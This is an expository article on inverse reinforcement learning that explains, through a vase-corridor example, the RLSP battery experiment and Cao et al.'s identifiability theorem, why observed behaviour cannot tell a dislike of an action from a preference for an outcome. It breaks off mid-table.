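# Telling a preference against an action from a preference for an outcome by observed behaviour

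## Three readings of the same avoided action

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the branch of machine learning that infers a reward function from an agent's observed behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to states of the world, to actions, or to the steps from one state to the next. IRL methods assume that the agent, usually a person, tries to collect as much reward as possible over time, and they look for a reward function that would account for her choices. Several very different reward functions often fit the same choices. For example, someone who avoids an action may object to the action itself or to what follows from it, and she may choose the same way in both cases.

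The vase corridor is a small example that keeps the arithmetic short. A person can take either of two ways from one end of a corridor to the other. If she takes the short way, she walks through the spot where a vase stands and breaks the vase. The long way goes around it. Each trip ends in a final state, with the vase either broken or intact, where she stays for good and has no more decisions to make. Over many trips, each starting afresh with an intact vase, she takes the long way 90% of the time. The extra walking takes negligible effort.

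Her behaviour allows at least three readings. She may dislike walking through in itself, which would be an *act penalty*, a negative reward for making a certain movement, whatever follows from it. She may not want to be the one who breaks the vase, which would be a *causation penalty*, a negative reward for bringing about a result that would not have occurred had she done nothing. Or she may want the vase to be whole, which would be an *outcome reward*, a reward for the world being in a certain state, whoever or whatever brought it about.

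Suppose a household robot copies her values and meets two situations she never faced. In one, somebody has put the vase in a cupboard; in the other, a cat is about to knock it off its stand. A robot with the act penalty would still go the long way round the empty spot, and would do nothing about the cat. A robot with the causation penalty would take the short way once the vase was gone, but would also leave the cat alone, since the cat would be causing the breakage. A robot with the outcome reward would take the short way past the empty spot and would stop the cat.

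The act penalty sounds more plausible for opening other people's letters than for vases, because many people would refuse to open the letters even if they were certain that it would have no consequences.

### States, actions and values

The standard model behind IRL is the Markov decision process. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) presents it in the form that suits the corridor. A *state* is a complete description of everything in the situation that affects what can happen next. The corridor has three states: the start, a final state with the vase broken, and a final state with it intact. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state. She can choose "short" or "long" at the start, and can only stay put in each final state. A *transition* is the step to the next state, and in general its probability depends on the current state and the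 action. In the corridor, "short" always leads to the broken vase and "long" always leads to the intact one. A *policy* is the probability with which the agent takes each action in each state. At the start, hers is 0.9 for "long" and 0.1 for "short". Observing her choices can reveal at most her policy.

Rewards that come later count for less. With a *discount factor* of 0.9, a reward one step ahead counts for 0.9 of its size, a reward two steps ahead for 0.81, and so on. A reward of 1 at every step for ever therefore adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The *value* of a state, written V, is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect from that state onwards. The value of an action in a state, written Q, is the reward it earns at once plus the discounted value of the state it leads to:

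Q(state, action) = reward now + 0.9 × V(next state)

An agent who always took the action with the highest value would never take the short way at all. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of IRL and its counterpart in economics, point out that in the basic model one action almost always comes out best, so a policy that mixes actions cannot in general be optimal. Real people do mix. To accommodate them, much of the field uses the *softmax* rule, under which the agent takes better actions more often but not always:

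probability of an action = exp(Q/λ), divided by the sum of exp(Q/λ) over all the actions open to her

λ is the choice noise. The agent chooses almost evenly among her options when λ is large, and almost always picks the best one when λ is close to zero. In the corridor, λ is 1.

Under this rule the odds of one action against another depend only on the difference between their values. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, derives the relation by taking logarithms of the two probabilities and subtracting, and for the corridor it gives

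Q(start, long) − Q(start, short) = ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.197

So if she takes the long way 90% of the time and the short way 10%, the long way is worth 2.197 more to her than the short way. This figure depends on the assumed noise, λ. If λ were 2, the same behaviour would imply a gap of 4.394, so the example fixes λ in advance.

Without noise, an observer would learn less from the corridor. A strict maximiser would take the long way on every trip whether she cared about the vase a great deal or hardly at all, so her behaviour would show only which route she preferred. The observer can estimate how strong the preference is from the one trip in ten that goes through the vase.

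Economists who study dynamic discrete choice, the estimation of preferences from sequences of decisions, attribute those lapses to momentary influences that the observer cannot see, such as being late one day or having a sore knee another. IRL researchers more often assume that the agent gets a small bonus for varying her choices. Kang proves that if the momentary influences follow the usual distribution, suitably scaled, the two accounts produce the same policy from the same rewards, so no record of states and actions could distinguish them. AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) notes that most IRL algorithms use one of three models of how preferences produce behaviour: strict optimality, the softmax rule applied to the values of an otherwise optimal agent (Boltzmann rationality), or a version in which the agent also values variety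 in her later choices (causal entropy maximisation). In the corridor she has no later choices, so the last two models are equivalent.

Each of the three readings can now have a number, chosen to produce exactly the gap of 2.197.

| Reading | Reward | Value of "short" | Value of "long" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act penalty | −2.197 for walking the short way | −2.197 | 0 | 2.197 |
| Causation penalty | −2.197 for breaking a vase that would otherwise have stood | −2.197 | 0 | 2.197 |
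| Outcome reward | 0.244 for each step that begins with the vase whole | 0.244 | 2.441 | 2.197 |

If the outcome reward gives her 0.244 at every step with a whole vase, the intact final state is worth ten times that, 2.441. At the start, one step earlier, that state is worth 0.9 × 2.441 = 2.197. The vase is also whole at the start, but this adds 0.244 to both ways and so doesn't change the difference between them.

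The act penalty and the causation penalty have identical entries. In this corridor the short way always breaks the vase and nothing else does, so a penalty for the movement applies on exactly the same occasions as a penalty for causing the breakage. Cao and colleagues point out more generally that, within one fixed environment, a reward that depends on the next state is equivalent to one that depends only on the state and action, because one can replace it with its average over the possible next states. The two penalties are still different rules, because they would lead her to act differently in other environments.

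### From choices back to a reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to recover the reward function from a record of states, actions and next states that omits the rewards. Cao and colleagues divide the work into estimating the policy from the observed choices and inferring the reward from that policy.

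A longer record of the same walk would make the estimate more precise, but it wouldn't help an observer choose between the three readings, because all three predict exactly 90%. After 100 trips, the observed share of trips taken the long way would typically miss the true 90% by about three percentage points, and the inferred gap might come out as 1.9 or 2.6. After 10,000 trips, the typical error would be 0.3 points.

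This is a failure of identification. A reward function is *identifiable* when the data fix it, up to differences that one has declared not to matter. Some differences are indeed harmless. If every reward in the corridor rose by 1, both ways would gain 10 in value and the gap would stay where it was. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat two reward functions as equivalent if they lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible environment, and they show that adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number never changes that behaviour. The multiplication is a matter of units, like counting in cents instead of dollars. (It is harmless only for a strict maximiser, or where the noise is unknown. With λ fixed at 1, doubling every reward in the corridor would double the gap and raise the share of long ways to 98.8%.)

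Amin and Singh call this kind of unidentifiability "representational" and distinguish it from the "experimental" kind, where two reward functions both fit the behaviour observed so far but would lead to different behaviour somewhere else. The vase corridor has the experimental kind. Its three readings are different preferences that would lead her to act differently in front of an empty spot or a cat, but the same way in the one place where anyone has watched her. Other readings are also possible, since Cao and colleagues prove that infinitely many reward functions fit a given policy.

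People studied this question before it had its present name. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, worked back from an optimal policy, in some simple cases, to the criteria that would lead to it. A year later Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, posed the problem of finding all the performance measures under which a given rule for an automatic controller is the best one, which allows for more than one answer. He solved it for linear systems with quadratic costs and a single control variable. Economists took up similar questions in the 1970s to recover people's utilities from their choices.

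Ng and Russell (2000) brought the problem into machine learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They observed that a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because all actions are then equally good and whatever the agent does is optimal. This is the extreme case of what they called degeneracy, where a great many reward functions make the same observed policy optimal. As a rule of thumb, their algorithms select, from the rewards that fit, one that makes the observed policy better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. This gives a usable answer, but nothing in the data shows that it is the agent's own reward.

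Further observation does not rule out the zero reward either. Amin and Singh explain that it is consistent with any series of experiments, because an agent who is indifferent to everything may happen to behave like one who is not. They conclude that an algorithm should be judged only on agents who do care about something.

Assuming softmax choice removes this particular degeneracy. With zero reward everywhere, both ways through the corridor have a value of zero, and the rule predicts that she takes each of them half the time. She takes the long way nine times in ten, so she cares about something. The noise assumption therefore rules out indifference, but all three readings still fit her behaviour, so the question about the vase remains open. The original formulation avoided part of that question through its notation. Ng and Russell attached rewards only to states, as Amin and Singh also do,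 and that notation cannot express a dislike of the movement itself.

### Why the policy is not enough

As long as the corridor stays the same, anyone who knows her policy, which is to take the long way 90% of the time, can predict her next walk and build a robot that walks as she does. Simple imitation methods copy behaviour in this way.

The choice of reading matters when the surroundings change. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a copied policy, which is tied to the environment it came from, with a reward, which can in principle carry over to a new one. Suppose somebody moves the vase from the short way to the long way. A robot that copied her policy would now break it nine times in ten. A robot with the causation penalty or the outcome reward, at the strength given above, would recalculate its values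 and take the short way nine times in ten. A robot with the act penalty would still avoid the short way, and so would break the vase as often as the imitator.

Economists call the general argument the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas. People's decision rules depend on their circumstances, so a model that records only the rules will fail when the circumstances change. Rawat and Rust illustrate the alternative with the Danish tax on new cars. The tax had long been among the highest in the world, and it had varied too little for anyone to measure the effect of a cut directly from past behaviour. Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated what Danish car owners wanted, then computed what they would do under taxes that Denmark had never tried. In their simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol left most citizens better off, raised more revenue from cars and reduced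 carbon dioxide emissions.

The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of has a similar purpose. Google Maps used 110 million recorded trips to estimate a 360-million-parameter model of drivers' route preferences, covering factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery. The routes it recommended were 16 to 24% better by the project's own measure. The same ambiguity as in the vase corridor could arise on any road. A driver who never takes a certain street may dislike the street or the traffic on it, and a model that penalised the street itself would keep sending people around it after the traffic had gone.

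A reward is thus more useful than a policy only to the extent that it is correct in the respects that matter in the new situation. Villin and colleagues still describe IRL as fundamentally ill-posed because demonstrations in one fixed environment determine only part of the reward, and what an observer learns from them transfers only to environments where that part is enough to decide what to do. An observer of the corridor learns that the long way is worth 2.197 more than the short way, but a robot facing the cat would also need to know what accounts for the difference.

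## The battery experiment: two explanations that always occur together

In the vase corridor, a movement and its result always occur together, so an observer cannot tell which of them the person minds. Two results can also occur together. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) describe such a case in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, where a person called Alice had put a battery into a toy train in a small simulated world. Their algorithm inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and also that she disliked batteries. They remark in a parenthesis that these two preferences are "nearly indistinguishable", though the robot still did its job. The corridor question starts from that remark, because a robot that must avoid some changes and make others needs to know which of the two preferences Alice has.

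### One snapshot and its possible pasts

A *side effect* is a change an agent makes to its surroundings that is not part of its stated task. Designers struggle to rule out side effects in advance because they would have to list everything that should stay unchanged. If Alice's robot earns reward only for reaching the purple door, and she forgets to mention the vase in its way, the robot will walk through the vase.

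Shah and colleagues proposed inferring the missing part from the state of the house. Alice has lived there for some time, so the house already reflects what she wants. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) explain the reasoning for the vase in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*. If Alice had wanted the vase broken, she would have broken it, and if she hadn't cared, she would probably have broken it on one of her walks. An intact vase is therefore evidence that she wants it intact.

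Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP) is a form of IRL that uses a single observed state, the state of the world when the robot starts, and none of Alice's actions. To make up for the missing data, its designers give it a complete model of how the world responds to each action, the number of steps T for which Alice has been acting, and a list of *features*, which are measurable properties of a state, such as the number of broken vases. The reward of a state is a weighted sum of its features, and the algorithm has to find the weights. It assumes that Alice follows the version of the softmax rule that also values variety in later choices.

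RLSP begins with trial weights and works out how a person with those weights would behave. It then considers every sequence of T steps that could have ended in the observed state, and adds up their probabilities:

P(snapshot | weights) = sum of P(past | weights) over all pasts that end in the snapshot

RLSP looks for the weights that make the snapshot most probable. It treats each possible past as if it were a recorded demonstration and computes how ordinary IRL would adjust the weights to fit it. It averages these adjustments, counting a past more heavily the more probable it is given the snapshot, then changes the weights slightly and repeats. In a small grid, it can compute this average one time step at a time, reusing earlier results, without listing every past.

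In the vase corridor the sum has one term, because after a single trip an intact vase has only one possible past, the long way. A person with the outcome reward of 0.244 per step leaves the vase intact with probability 0.9, and a person who doesn't care leaves it intact with probability 0.5, so one trip is weak evidence. If nobody replaces a broken vase, a person who doesn't care has only about a one in a thousand chance (0.5¹⁰) of leaving it intact after ten trips, so an intact vase is then strong evidence that she cares. Dust on the vase, by contrast, gathers under almost any reward function, as Shah and Krasheninnikov point out, so RLSP can explain it without a preference for dust.

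### A train that needs batteries

The battery environment is a grid with doors and a toy train on a track. Alice or the robot can pick up a battery and put it into the train, and nothing replaces the batteries they use. The train stops if it runs for 10 steps without a new battery. There are two batteries when Alice starts and one when the robot arrives, by which time the train is running. The features are the number of batteries, whether the train is operational, each possible position of the train, and each door.

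Shah and colleagues scored the robot by a true reward for a running train and for being at the purple door. They gave the robot this whole reward in the easy version, and only the part about the purple door in the hard version, so there it had to learn about the train from the snapshot. In both versions, the robot acted on the sum of the stated reward and the inferred one, with an adjustable balance between them.

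RLSP gave the running train a positive weight and batteries a negative one. The robot solved both versions. It picked up the remaining battery and stayed at the purple door except to deliver the battery to the train.

The false weight on batteries could not have lowered RLSP's score. Putting the battery into the train keeps the train running and also leaves one battery fewer, so both parts of the inferred reward favour the same action. The true reward has no term for batteries, so the robot lost nothing by acting as though Alice disliked them. The result is good evidence that RLSP can learn from a snapshot that some side effects are welcome, but it doesn't show whether RLSP can tell a wish for a running train from a wish to be rid of batteries.

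Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with three other methods. A robot that followed only the stated reward solved the easy version but let the train run out of power in the hard one. A second robot was penalised for any departure from the features it had first observed. The third used relative reachability, which penalises an agent for making states harder to reach than if it had done nothing. Using up a battery incurs both penalties, so the second and third robots failed the hard version and solved the easy one only if the penalty was small. Neither method takes into account that Alice had used up a battery herself.

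### How the prior divides one difference between two weights

An idealised version of the arithmetic helps explain RLSP's answer. Suppose the data only contrast two situations, "two batteries, train stopped" and "one battery, train running", and Alice has brought about the second. Let w_train be the weight on a running train and w_battery the weight on each battery.

one battery, train running: w_train + w_battery

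two batteries, train stopped: 2 × w_battery

difference: w_train − w_battery

Alice's behaviour can reveal only the difference between the weight she gives the running train and the weight she gives each battery. If the difference is 2, the weights might be +2 for the train and 0 for batteries, which is the natural assumption. They might also be 0 for the train and −2 for batteries, in which case she put the battery in the train to get rid of it. Or she might like both, with +5 for the train and +3 for each battery. All three pairs of weights predict the same choice with the same probability.

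RLSP has to return one pair of weights, and which pair it returns depends on the *prior*, an assumption about how plausible different weights are before looking at the data. Shah and colleagues used a Gaussian prior, a bell curve that makes weights less plausible the further they are from zero. If it is centred on zero and equally wide for both weights, the most plausible pair is the one with the smallest sum of squares.

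| w_train | w_battery | Difference | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 | −2 | 2 | 4 |
| +5 | +3 | 2 | 34 |
| +1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |

The prior makes the last pair the most plausible. With a standard deviation of 1, that pair is e ≈ 2.7 times as plausible as the first, although nothing Alice did favours it. A search that started with both weights at zero would reach the same even split without a prior, because each step that raised one weight would lower the other by the same amount.

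The even split also depends on how the designer measures the features. Suppose she records the total charge in the spare batteries instead of the number of batteries, and each battery holds 10 steps' worth of charge. The two situations now differ by one running train and 10 units of charge, and the same prior gives about +0.02 to the train and −0.198 to each unit of charge, or −1.98 per battery. Alice's behaviour hasn't changed, but the algorithm now attributes almost all of it to a dislike of batteries.

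In the actual experiment, the two features were less closely tied. The train runs for a while with both batteries unused, so the timing of Alice's delivery carries some information. Someone who only wanted to be rid of batteries would have no reason to wait until the train needed one. Shah and colleagues report the signs of the two weights but not their sizes, so an exactly even split describes only the idealised case.

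A single pair of weights also doesn't show how uncertain the answer is. In the idealised case, the data determine the difference between the weights but leave their sum as uncertain as it was before. If the prior has a standard deviation of 1, each weight is still uncertain by about 0.7 either way, so +2 and 0 remains quite plausible. Shah and colleagues describe a second algorithm that samples from the range of plausible weights. They found it slower and noisier than RLSP, and in their tests they averaged the samples into a single answer, which in the idealised case would again be +1 and −1. They suggest that later work could use the full range to find the uncertain features and ask Alice about them.

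### Spare batteries and a bin

The false half of the inferred reward, the penalty on batteries, was harmless because the train was there to take the battery. In an untested thought experiment, the same robot, with weights of +1 for a running train and −1 for each battery, is in a house that has no train. A drawer holds three spare batteries for a torch. The robot could increase its reward by throwing them in the kitchen bin.

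The robot loses 1 for each battery at every step, so it gains by throwing them away. With the corridor's discount factor of 0.9, getting rid of a battery from the next step onwards is worth 9 to the robot, which is enough to draw it away from many other tasks. If Alice's real weights are +2 and 0, she gains nothing and her torch won't work in the next power cut. If they are +5 and +3, she loses something she values in its own right. The robot helps her only if they are 0 and −2.

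In the house with the train, all three versions of Alice would have left the same snapshot, and RLSP would have scored equally well for each.

### A dislike of having batteries

RLSP's rewards, like those of Ng and Russell, depend only on states, so the negative weight applies to the presence of batteries and not to any act, such as handling them or throwing them away. Both explanations in the battery experiment are outcome rewards, one for a running train and one for having fewer batteries.

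The vase corridor is ambiguous in a different way, because not all of its rival explanations concern outcomes. If RLSP were given the corridor with its vase intact, it could only infer a preference about vases. The output "Alice dislikes broken vases" would not show whether she dislikes the act of walking through.

The two problems have the same arithmetic, because in both, several explanations change together in the data, which fix only a combination of their weights. Suppose RLSP's reward could also include an act penalty. In the corridor, the act penalty plus 9 times the reward per step for a whole vase must equal the gap of 2.197. A symmetric Gaussian prior would then give an act penalty of 0.027 and an outcome reward of 0.241 per step. The outcome would account for nearly 99% of the gap, because a reward that recurs at every step needs only a small weight to produce a large effect, and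 the prior favours small weights. A robot with these values would be almost indifferent between the two ways once the spot was empty. It would have settled the question in favour of the outcome without any evidence for that choice from her behaviour.

### Vases, trains and apples

The other four environments in the study show when a snapshot is informative. The table gives their results when Alice's starting state is known.

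| Method | Near vase | Toy train | Apples | Batteries, easy | Batteries, hard | Far-away vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reward only | fails | fails | fails | succeeds | fails | fails |
| Penalty for changed features | succeeds | fails | fails | with a small penalty | fails | succeeds |
| Relative reachability | succeeds | succeeds | fails | with a small penalty | fails | succeeds |
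| RLSP | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

In the room with the near vase, the robot had to reach the purple door, and the shortest path led through the vase. RLSP inferred a negative weight on broken vases, and the robot went around. RLSP also inferred a small positive weight on carpets. This is a milder form of the battery problem. In nearly all the pasts that RLSP considered, Alice walked on carpet on the way to her own door, so RLSP attributed some of the reward for reaching the door to walking on carpet.

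The toy train environment adds a moving train that breaks if someone steps on it, to test whether a method can distinguish changes the robot makes from changes that would happen anyway. RLSP gave broken trains a negative weight and gave the train's position no weight, since a preference about it would not help to explain the snapshot. The robot penalized for changed features broke the train at once, because a broken train's position no longer changes.

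In the apple environment the stated reward was zero everywhere, so the robot had to infer its task from the snapshot alone. The basket was empty when Alice started and held two apples when the robot arrived. RLSP inferred that apples in the basket are good, that apples on trees are bad, and that carrying an apple is slightly good. The robot correctly harvested apples, but Shah and colleagues call the other two weights spurious. Each apple Alice picked left a tree and ended up in the basket, so a dislike of apples on trees explains her harvest almost as well as a liking for apples in the basket. A robot with that dislike might strip the trees even where there was no basket.

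RLSP failed in the room with the far-away vase. The vase stood on the robot's route but far from any sensible route between Alice's starting point and her goal. She would have left it whole whether or not she cared about it, so RLSP gave it a weight close to zero and the robot walked through it. With the two penalty methods, the robot avoided the vase because those methods don't rely on Alice's behaviour. However, they failed with the apples and the hard battery task because they don't distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones.

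### Where Alice started and how long she acted

In these tests RLSP was given the exact starting state, which a real robot would rarely have. Shah and colleagues repeated the tests with every starting state equally likely. The weights changed, but the robot still succeeded wherever it had before, and it now also avoided breaking the far-away vase. The added possible pasts included some in which Alice had started at the purple door, from which her shortest route would have led through the vase. The inferred preference for carpets also shrank to almost nothing, because in many of the added pasts Alice did not cross any.

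The dislike of batteries became only slightly weaker. RLSP now allowed for the possibility that one battery was already gone before Alice began, in which case she had done nothing to get rid of it. The results for carpets and batteries differ because a new starting point gives Alice new ways to reach her door without crossing a carpet, but no starting point lets her power the train without using a battery.

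The assumed length of Alice's past, T, matters more. RLSP performed worse when T was set too short, since one or two actions could have served many different goals. When T was set too long, RLSP still learned what to avoid, because a vase that has stayed intact for longer is stronger evidence that Alice avoids breaking it. But it did worse at learning tasks, because collecting only two apples in 100 steps would imply that Alice cares little for apples. Similarly, a past of 100 steps would require Alice to have waited until the 98th step to put the battery in, and no reward function explains that well. In the worst cases the robot did about as well as it would have done with the stated reward alone, which Shah and colleagues describe as a graceful decline. In the apple environment, however, the stated reward was zero, so it gave the robot no guidance about the task.

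Even with the right T, the inferred reward is a poor guide on its own. RLSP assumes that Alice has already arranged the world to suit her, so the reward it infers will usually rank the observed state very highly, and a robot that follows only that reward would tend to leave everything as it is. Shah calls this a "status quo bias" in his 2020 dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*. If Alice's room is messy because she has had no time to clean it, the robot will not learn from the snapshot to clean it. Shah recommends using the snapshot to form an initial belief about Alice's reward, which the robot then updates as it interacts with her.

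### Larger worlds and later work

The original RLSP works only in worlds small enough to compute every state. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended it to simulated robots with continuous movements. The extended algorithm, Deep RLSP, uses neural networks to simulate backwards from the snapshot. One network predicts the action Alice has just taken, another predicts the state she took it in, and the two alternate until they have produced a plausible past. The algorithm then simulates a person acting on the current reward from the start of that past, and compares the average features of the two sequences. It raises the weight of features more common in the backward sequence and lowers the weight of those more common in the forward one. Suppose the snapshot contains a whole vase and the current reward favours breaking it. The backward sequence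 will contain a whole vase and the forward sequence a broken one, so the algorithm will correct the weight.

In these larger worlds, a separate network learns the features from recorded movement, so nobody has to list them by hand. The reward is still a weighted sum of those features. Lindner and colleagues did not let a network learn the whole reward freely because a single state contains too little information. The network might assign a reward of 1 to the observed state and 0 to everything else.

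Deep RLSP was tested on simple simulated bodies, including a two-legged runner known as the half-cheetah. From one snapshot of a runner trained to go forwards, it inferred a reward that led to an average score of 4,591 over three runs. With ten snapshots, the average was 6,917. The runner that had supplied the snapshots scored 13,236. The algorithm also learned to balance the half-cheetah on its front leg from one snapshot, though the body sometimes fell over. A much simpler method, which rewards states for resembling the snapshot, did better than Deep RLSP at running backwards (12,443 against 5,730 from one snapshot) but could not reproduce the balancing.

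Lindner and colleagues also reran the original grid environments with the hand-written features. Deep RLSP behaved as RLSP had in all of them, including the battery environment. The simpler method inferred that batteries should not be used up, because the snapshot contained a battery. RLSP had given batteries a negative weight from the same snapshot. The true reward gives batteries no weight, so the two methods erred in opposite directions. The researchers evaluated the robot's behaviour in the same world as before, where a negative weight on batteries does no harm, so the rerun did not resolve the ambiguity.

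A more recent cognitive science study, *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023), avoids the problem by assumption. It models how people guess someone's goal from a single picture. The paper criticises RLSP as highly sensitive to the assumed T, and its own method adds up pasts of every length. The method's guesses agreed well with those of 200 participants. In one of the study's worlds, an agent needs a key to reach a gem behind a door. When people saw the agent next to the green key, they concluded that it wanted the blue gem, and the model's guess was the same. But the model assumes that the agent has exactly one goal, which is one of the gems, and this rules out the possibility that the agent wants the key for its own sake. If RLSP had similarly assumed that Alice uses batteries only as a means to something else, it would have had no reason to infer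 that she dislikes them.

The same problem arises in learning from stated preferences, where a person compares two courses of action and says which she prefers. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) notes that many reward functions can agree with all of her answers and that, without further information, the algorithm ends up with an arbitrary one. *CRED* (2026) uses weighted features, as RLSP does, so a comparison can reveal only the sign of the weights multiplied by the difference in features. If every pair of options Alice sees trades one battery for a running train, all her answers concern the same difference, w_train − w_battery, however many she gives. *CRED* therefore chooses the surroundings as well as the questions, varying the terrain and the placement of objects, for example, to make her answers more informative.

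## Why a reward on actions alone fits any behaviour

An observer of the vase corridor knows only the gap of 2.197 between the values of the two ways. That gap could come from an act penalty, an outcome reward, or any mix of the two. Cao and colleagues' first theorem describes every reward function that produces a given policy for any softmax agent in a fixed environment. One of these functions always rewards actions alone, regardless of where they lead. Watching an agent in a single environment therefore can't rule out that the agent simply prefers some actions to others.

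### The formula for every reward that fits

The theorem covers any policy that gives every available action a probability above zero. Take such a policy π, and let v be any function that assigns a number to each state. Then the following reward function produces exactly that policy:

f(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) − γ E[v(s′)] + v(s)

The current state is s, the action is a, and the next state is s′. π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Its logarithm is zero for an action the agent always takes and more negative for rarer actions, and the choice noise λ converts it into units of reward. E[v(s′)] is the average of v over the possible next states, and γ is the discount factor, 0.9 in the corridor. Subtracting γE[v(s′)] avoids double-counting what the agent will gain later by reaching a good state. The last term, v(s), is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't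 affect the choice made there.

The derivation starts from the value of a state. For a softmax agent this is

V(s) = λ ln [sum of exp(Q(s, a)/λ) over all her actions]

which is slightly more than the value of her best action, because it includes her bonus for varying her choices. The softmax rule divides exp(Q/λ) by the same sum, so it can be written as π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ). Taking logarithms gives λ ln π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Since Q is the reward now plus the discounted value of the next state,

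λ ln π(a|s) = f(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s)

Moving the two V terms to the other side gives the formula in the theorem, with V in place of v. So every reward function that produces the policy has this form.

The theorem also holds in the other direction, so any v gives a reward f that produces the policy π. Suppose the agent has the reward f and expects v(s′) from the next state. Her value for an action is then f(s, a) + γ E[v(s′)]. The discounted terms cancel, leaving λ ln π(a|s) + v(s). If she applies the softmax rule to these values, v(s) drops out and she takes each action with probability π(a|s). Because the probabilities add up to 1, the value of the state is v(s), as she expected.

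No other values are consistent with the same reward. Suppose her true values exceeded v somewhere, and let D be the largest excess. An excess in one state can only come from excesses in the states that follow, discounted by 0.9, so D is at most 0.9 × D, which is impossible for a positive number. A similar argument rules out a shortfall.

Economists had a version of this result much earlier. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar, who proved in 2002 that behaviour leaves one such function of the state undetermined in dynamic discrete choice models.

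### One free number for each state

Cao and colleagues also give a short counting argument. With n states and k actions in each, a reward function consists of n × k numbers. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1), because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state. In a house with ten states and four actions in each, the observer learns only 30 of the 40 numbers needed.

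The corridor has three states, with two actions at the start and one in each final state, so its reward function has four numbers: the reward for "short", the reward for "long", and the rewards for staying put with the vase broken and with it intact. Her policy gives one number, the 90%. That leaves three free numbers, v(start), v(broken) and v(intact).

Most of this freedom is harmless. Raising v(start) adds the same amount to both ways. Raising v(broken) and v(intact) together adds to the value of both final states and takes the same amount off both ways. What matters is the difference between v(intact) and v(broken), which is how much better it is for her to end up with a whole vase than with a broken one. Subtracting the formula for "short" from the formula for "long" gives

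f(long) − f(short) = 2.197 − 0.9 × (v(intact) − v(broken))

The action must account for whatever the final state does not. The only thing the observer cannot determine is therefore how much she cares about the vase, which is what he wanted to know.

Cao and colleagues trace the problem to Q, which combines the immediate reward with the agent's preferences about the future. The agent's choices reveal differences in Q but not how much of Q comes from each part.

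### Setting v to zero

If v is zero in every state, the formula reduces to

f(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s)

The reward for each action is now the logarithm of that action's probability, and it no longer depends on the next state. In the corridor the reward is −0.105 for "long", −2.303 for "short" and zero for staying put. An agent with this reward gains and loses nothing after the first move, so she compares −0.105 with −2.303 and takes the long way 90% of the time.

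This reward fits because it is the natural logarithm of the probability that the policy gives each action. If she had taken the long way 60% of the time, the rewards would have been −0.511 for the long way and −0.916 for the other, and the fit would still have been exact. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, call it a pseudo-reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it a myopic reward, because the agent loses nothing by ignoring the future.

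Some well-known methods arrive at this reward implicitly. Maximum-entropy IRL assumes that the probability of a whole path increases exponentially with the total reward along it. Cao and colleagues compare this with the behaviour of a softmax agent and conclude that the assumption amounts to treating v as constant. They say that many IRL methods tacitly assume a myopic demonstrator.

Adversarial IRL trains a classifier to distinguish the person's steps from a learning agent's, and trains the agent to make its steps indistinguishable from hers. Kang shows that if this training succeeds perfectly and actions have deterministic effects, the classifier's score for each step equals the logarithm of the probability that the person takes that action in that state. Deriving a reward from that score requires further assumptions, including that the reward depends only on states.

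A method that assumed the person was myopic would have to attribute the whole gap to the act of walking through. Someone who looked only one step ahead and had the outcome reward would get 0.244 whichever way she went, since the vase is whole at the start, so she would take each way half the time. The Gaussian prior on weights, applied to the same corridor, attributed nearly 99% of the gap to the vase, and her behaviour does not support either answer over the other.

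### Rival rewards for the vase corridor

Both the act penalty and the outcome reward follow from the formula with a suitable v. For the act penalty, v is zero in both final states and 0.105 at the start:

f(start, long) = −0.105 − 0 + 0.105 = 0

f(start, short) = −2.303 − 0 + 0.105 ≈ −2.197

For the outcome reward, v(intact) is 2.441, v(broken) is zero and v(start) is 2.547:

f(start, long) = −0.105 − 0.9 × 2.441 + 2.547 ≈ 0.244

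f(start, short) = −2.303 − 0.9 × 0 + 2.547 = 0.244

f(intact, stay) = 0 − 0.9 × 2.441 + 2.441 = 0.244

Mixtures of the two fit as well. If p is the penalty on "short" and w is the reward for each step with a whole vase, every pair with p + 9w = 2.197 produces the same 90%. For instance, a penalty of 1.099 and a reward of 0.122 per step each make up half of the gap. In any environment, averaging two reward functions that fit, with weights that add up to 1, gives another that fits, because v enters the formula only by addition and multiplication by fixed numbers.

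The weights can also lie outside the range 0 to 1. For example, twice the act penalty minus the outcome reward also fits. It describes a person who would rather the vase were broken, with a reward of −0.244 for each step it is whole, but who dislikes walking through so much that she usually leaves it standing.

| Reward function | v(start) | v(broken) | v(intact) | "Short" | "Long" | Staying, vase broken | Staying, vase intact |
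|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.303 | −0.105 | 0 | 0 |
| Act penalty | 0.105 | 0 | 0 | −2.197 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
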